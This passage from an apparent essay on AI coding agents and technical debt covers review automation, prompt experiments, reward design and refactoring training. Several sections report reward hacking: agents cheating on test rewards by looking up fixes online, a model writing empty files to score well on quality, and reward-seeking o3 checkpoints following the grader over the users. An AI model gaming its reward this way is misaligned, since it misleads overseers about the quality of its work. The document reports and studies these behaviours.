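People also approve code without noticing its debt. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments and found that people were more often neutral or positive about agents' pull requests than about other people's. They think agents' code looks plausible enough for reviewers to relax and overlook duplication. That is reasonable, but they didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates. Reviewers can politely ask for a duplicate function to be removed, and they may see no point in getting angry with a bot.

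Xia and Miller object to automating review for a different reason. Human review ties the amount of code that enters a project, however loosely, to what people can keep up with. A team that relies on automated review to merge code faster than that would fall behind as soon as it tried to bring back human reviewers. They don't claim that automated reviewers are worse at finding problems. A team could meet part of this objection by capping the number of changes that agents may merge each day, as Zechner suggests, but it would lose some of the speed it wanted from the agents.

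### Rules that apply everywhere at once

Defenders of automated checks can reply that human care is unreliable too. A conscientious programmer improves only the code she touches, and she may cut corners under a deadline. Once a team writes a rule into its harness, the rule applies to every later session. OpenAI's team gets this benefit when it turns a reviewer's comment into a check. For known problems that software can recognise reliably, automated checks are better than relying on programmers' care.

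But a bad rule also applies everywhere at once. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments, for example, failed every honest solution and accepted the cheats. Someone has to notice such mistakes and then find out whether agents have already adapted their code to them. Someone also has to notice each new kind of problem before the team can write a rule against it.

Automated review also gives people more to read. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 reported an average of about 6.3 findings per pull request. At that rate, OpenAI's project, with 300 pull requests a month, would produce about 1,900 findings. If a person spent one minute on each, sorting them would take about 31 hours a month. Ordinary changes may produce fewer findings, because every pull request in the benchmark contained a bug. Agents can deal with many findings themselves, but they can't settle a disagreement about what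 the program should do if nobody has written that down.

Yang and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports merging without human supervision only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. People's time is best spent on large or consequential changes, and on those that depend on knowledge the reviewing agent doesn't have. But a team that reads only these won't learn what its automated checks are missing elsewhere, so it should also read a random sample of the changes that passed. If a share r of those changes contains a serious problem, a sample of m will include at least one with probability

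1 − (1 − r)^m.

If 5% of changes have the problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even a small team can read 60 changes a month, but its reviewers will only find the problem if they still know the program well enough to recognise it.

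## Can training or instructions give agents craft norms?

Teams would need less review if agents wrote well-structured code. A human profession changes its habits slowly, but a team can rewrite its agents' instructions in an afternoon, and retraining a model changes every later session that uses it. If either method produced lasting good habits, it could substitute for the craft that agents lack.

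### What instructions change

Orlanski and colleagues tested instructions on SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They compared an ordinary prompt, which told the agent only to solve the task and keep track of its dependencies, with two others. An "anti-slop" prompt asked for clean, documented code without enormous functions, and listed habits to avoid, such as abnormal error checks, trivial wrapper functions, deep nesting and comments that a person wouldn't write. A "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it. It also listed much the same habits to avoid.

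In the table, a checkpoint counts as fully solved only if the program passes every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints:

| Model | Prompt | Fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
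| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner for all three models. With the anti-slop prompt, programs by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were less eroded than the average human repository (0.34). But the prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average, and the share of checkpoints that agents fully solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. These drops are based on small numbers. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8% to 9.2% means it solved 18 of 196 checkpoints instead of 29, and each model had only one run per prompt. If the drops are real, one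 possible reason is that an agent told to avoid extra checks also leaves out some that unusual inputs require.

With one exception, the prompts did not stop the code from getting worse as agents extended it. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was cleaner at the end of a problem than at the start. GPT-5.5, a later model with lower erosion overall, did not repeat this result, so the exception is weak evidence that instructions can halt the decline.

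A cleaner start is still worth something. The anti-slop prompt lowered average erosion by about 0.24, and erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint across all the agents in the benchmark. If the prompt leaves that growth rate unchanged, it delays any given level of erosion by

0.24 / 0.0264 ≈ 9 checkpoints.

SlopCodeBench problems have at most eight checkpoints, so they end before the benefit disappears, but it would eventually disappear in a project that agents extend for years.

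Instructions did less in a second set of experiments. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of AI-written code, then reran some of the methods on shorter tasks. When a model had a single attempt, adding a request for quality increased maintainability warnings by 4 to 7 per thousand lines for all four models. Many of these tasks already asked for something like clear names or short functions, so the experiment partly measured the effect of asking for quality twice.

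Kadam also had models make four attempts, then used a ranking program that discarded those that failed the visible tests and kept the one with the fewest warnings. Adding the request for quality did not clearly improve the results in any of 16 comparisons on other measures, such as complexity and security tests. An organisation that can rerun an agent cheaply may therefore gain more from choosing among its attempts than from asking it for quality.

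The two sets of results differ partly because Kadam asked for a general quality, while the anti-slop prompt listed specific habits to avoid. Hagatulah and colleagues similarly found that agents did much more refactoring when they had a list of specific problems. But the anti-slop prompt's results look better than they are, because the prompt told agents to avoid some of the same patterns that SlopCodeBench's verbosity score counts.

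### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

Training can change a model's habits without anyone having to write them into each prompt. But a reward based only on tests doesn't favour good structure, as a common form of reinforcement learning shows. It compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts and four pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average score is 0.25. Training reinforces each attempt according to its advantage, which is its score minus that average:

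passing attempt: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

failing attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

All four passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75, even if one calls an existing function and another pastes three copies of it. Training makes both kinds of solution more likely.

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, explains in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) why a better reward is hard to find. A developer needs a reward that is practical to calculate for huge numbers of attempts, reflects what people want, and is hard to game. Tests are practical to run at that scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of what people want. A model acting as judge can assess much more, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Expert reviewers are harder to fool, but there are too few of them.

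The Qwen Team found that agents cheated even on test-based rewards, for example by looking up the original fix online. It added a judge to filter out poorly specified tasks, and monitoring to catch cheating. The share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding it. If that also applies to rewards for code quality, teaching agents good habits will require ongoing work from developers.

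### Ranking the solutions that pass

One way to reward quality is to keep the tests and rank the solutions that pass them. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, Gagar, which Xiaomi used to train its MiMo models. A grading agent inspects all the attempts at a task together and can run the code. It scores the passing ones on how well the approach suits the problem (30% of the score), how precisely the agent carried it out (25%), whether the agent made only necessary changes (20%) and avoided side effects (15%), and how well the code fits the rest of the project (10%).

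The resulting rank gives each passing attempt a factor f, which is at most 1. Its advantage becomes

(1 − share of attempts that passed) × f / average f of the passing attempts.

Suppose the four passing attempts in the earlier example have factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. The average is 0.7375, so their advantages change from 0.75 each to about 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20. They still total 3, because the method moves credit from the worse solutions to the better ones. When Dong and colleagues cut the credit for worse solutions without moving it, the agent's attempts grew much longer and its results became unstable.

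After 28 training steps, the model trained with Gagar solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, while a model trained only on passing and failing solved 50.2%. In a blind comparison of their solutions to 30 of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the Gagar model an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the other model 3.70. Comparing the models at this point probably overstates Gagar's benefit, because the other model's success rate had fallen quickly from 58.5% eight steps earlier. Claude also scored the solutions on the same five criteria that Gagar had rewarded. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether later agents found the code easier to extend, which would be a better measure of debt.

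Gagar's criteria favour reusing a project's existing code and treat redundant helper functions as a fault, so training on them should discourage duplicates like those in Kakkar's codebase. The criteria also treat unrelated refactoring as a fault. This helps reviewers by keeping changes small, but programmers who follow Fowler's advice to repay debt gradually often tidy nearby code while adding a feature. An agent trained with Gagar would probably leave that code alone, so a team would have to assign the cleanup as a separate task.

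The method also trains agents only on tasks that some attempts pass and others fail. An agent that always succeeds at a kind of routine change therefore gets no training in how to make that change well, even though routine changes can create plenty of debt.

### Learning what the grader wants

Rewarding code quality alone, without tests, makes matters worse. In one study that Kadam reviewed, a model trained this way learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments. An empty file has no duplicated lines or complex functions, so it can get a perfect score. The methods in the review that avoided this problem also rewarded correct behaviour.

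A combined reward can teach models to avoid code-analysis warnings without teaching them to write code that people find easier to work with. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing tests without causing any such warnings. In the experiment with four attempts per task, the trained models' code had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the untrained models' code. But people who rated the code for readability and maintainability scored it only 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error.

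Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied a more general version of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader will reward. It is hard to detect because it behaves just like a model that follows the user's wishes whenever the grader and the user want the same thing. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives a programming example. Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) to ordinary loops. If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes them too.

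The researchers, most of them from Apollo Research, therefore trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers another, then measured whose preference each model followed. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

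This experiment didn't measure maintainability, and o3 is now an old model, but the result suggests how training for quality could fail to give agents craft norms. If training graders check the length of functions but rarely notice duplication across files, a reward-seeking agent could learn to write short functions and keep duplicating code. Its work would look careful wherever the graders checked.

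### Training agents to refactor

A developer can also train a model to imitate good work. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose $1,500 cleanup of five projects had brought only modest gains, built RefactorForge, a system that generates examples of refactoring. It used established programming tools to make a correct refactoring in a real Python project, then had a model write a short request for that change. A separate agent attempted the task without seeing the answer. The researchers kept 4,572 runs in which the agent made the requested change and the project's existing tests still passed, and used them to train their company's coding model further.

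The examples contained less than half a percent as much text as the code data in the model's previous round of training, but they had a clear effect:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Refactoring in Python | 43.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | Large refactorings in seven languages | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported problems | 62.0% | 67.0% |
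| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder fixes and new features | 49.0% | 50.2% |

These figures come from one harness, where only the RefactorBench gain was statistically significant. On the last two benchmarks, the model also improved under the other three harnesses. At building new projects, it improved under two harnesses and got worse under the other two. The model showed little sign of writing cleaner code in other work. In solving the same 111 tasks, it introduced 58 code smells before training and 54 after.

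The training covered a narrow range of refactorings. Renames made up 96.4% of the 5,704 tasks that RefactorForge generated, and only 25 involved removing an unused function. Hagatulah and colleagues found that agents already mostly do renames when left to their own judgement. RefactorForge relied on renames because software can check that every reference to the old name has changed. Splitting an overgrown class in two is harder to check, because somebody has to decide which parts belong together. The model failed every task of this kind in RefactorBench, before and after training.

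Some skills did transfer to new types of task. The model's success rate at bundling several inputs into one object rose from 0% to 75%, although RefactorForge had no tasks of that type. But each request specified which refactoring to do, so the model learned how to refactor but not when it was worthwhile. Deciding when to refactor is a large part of a programmer's craft, and training can't reward it until someone finds a way to grade it.

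### Are newer models cleaner?

If ordinary training were already giving models better habits, each generation should write cleaner code than the last. Kadam found that, across 13 models, those that solved more programming-contest problems also produced fewer maintainability warnings, with a correlation of −0.96. But the models ranged from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, so the correlation mostly shows that strong models write cleaner code than weak ones, rather than that each generation improves on the last.

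The original SlopCodeBench runs allow a better comparison between generations because they used the same prompt and reasoning setting. Among OpenAI's models, average erosion (lower is better) fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's, it rose over a similar period from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

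The November 2026 leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page adds newer models:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Fully solved | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
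| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best result so far, fully solving 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.33%). That is only three more than GPT-5.5, and Astra's code was more eroded. Reasoning effort seems to matter about as much as the choice of model. With more reasoning effort, erosion in Opus 5.5's code fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but each checkpoint cost about four times as much and the agent fully solved slightly fewer of them.

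We can't tell from these figures which model writes the cleanest code, because the leaderboard mixes effort levels and doesn't list the prompt used for each result. GPT-5.4 has the lowest erosion on the leaderboard, 0.28, and the other figures in its row match the run with the anti-slop prompt. An older model with a good instruction can therefore look cleaner than every newer one.

The verbosity scores are even harder to compare. Snorkel AI appears to have revised the measure, since it now lists 341 wasteful patterns, while the original paper used 137. The scores also don't fit the definition on the page, under which verbosity should include every line that matches a pattern. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.158 at the highest effort, even though 82.6% of its lines supposedly match one. Its low score is not good evidence that it writes more concisely.

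The erosion figures do show a risk of relying on a model for craft. Experienced programmers seldom lose good habits overnight, but a team that upgrades its model can start getting worse-structured code in every session at once. Before switching, the team should check that the new model's code works and compare its structure with that of the old model's code.

### Who retrains the model, and what happens to the old code

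The team that has to deal with an agent's technical debt rarely controls the agent's training. In Dong and colleagues' largest runs, each update to the model used about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 tasks. Few software teams could pay for that, and most rent a model whose weights they can't change. They can complain to the model's developer, but it has to weigh their complaint against the needs of its other customers.

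Owning the model helps less than one might expect. Ebrahimi and colleagues work at a company that trains its own model but fully retrains it on a fixed schedule. Between rounds, researchers test new training examples on a copy of the model and check that the examples don't harm its other abilities. Developers across the company share the model, so a habit that suits one team may annoy another.

A small team could instead train an open model, which would give it more control over the agent's habits but a much less capable agent. Kadam paid $5,900 for all the fine-tuning in the review's experiments, but the fine-tuned versions of the larger Gemma model solved only about 14% of DeepSWE tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% without any such training.

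Following the conventions of whatever project the agent is working on is a norm that could suit every team, and Gagar rewards it. This spreads good habits in a well-kept codebase but can lead the agent to copy bad ones in a neglected codebase. If a team's own instructions cause this, the team can correct them within minutes, but if the habit comes from training, the team has to work around it, change models or wait for the next version.

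Retraining also leaves existing code as it was. Suppose a program has L lines, a share d of which are duplicated or wasteful, and a better-trained agent adds A lines with a smaller share e. The new share is

(L × d + A × e) / (L + A).

If a program of 500,000 lines is 30% wasteful and an agent adds 100,000 lines that are 10% wasteful, the wasteful share falls to about 27%, but the original 150,000 wasteful lines remain. A better-trained model may be able to clean them up with less effort, but only if the team assigns that work.
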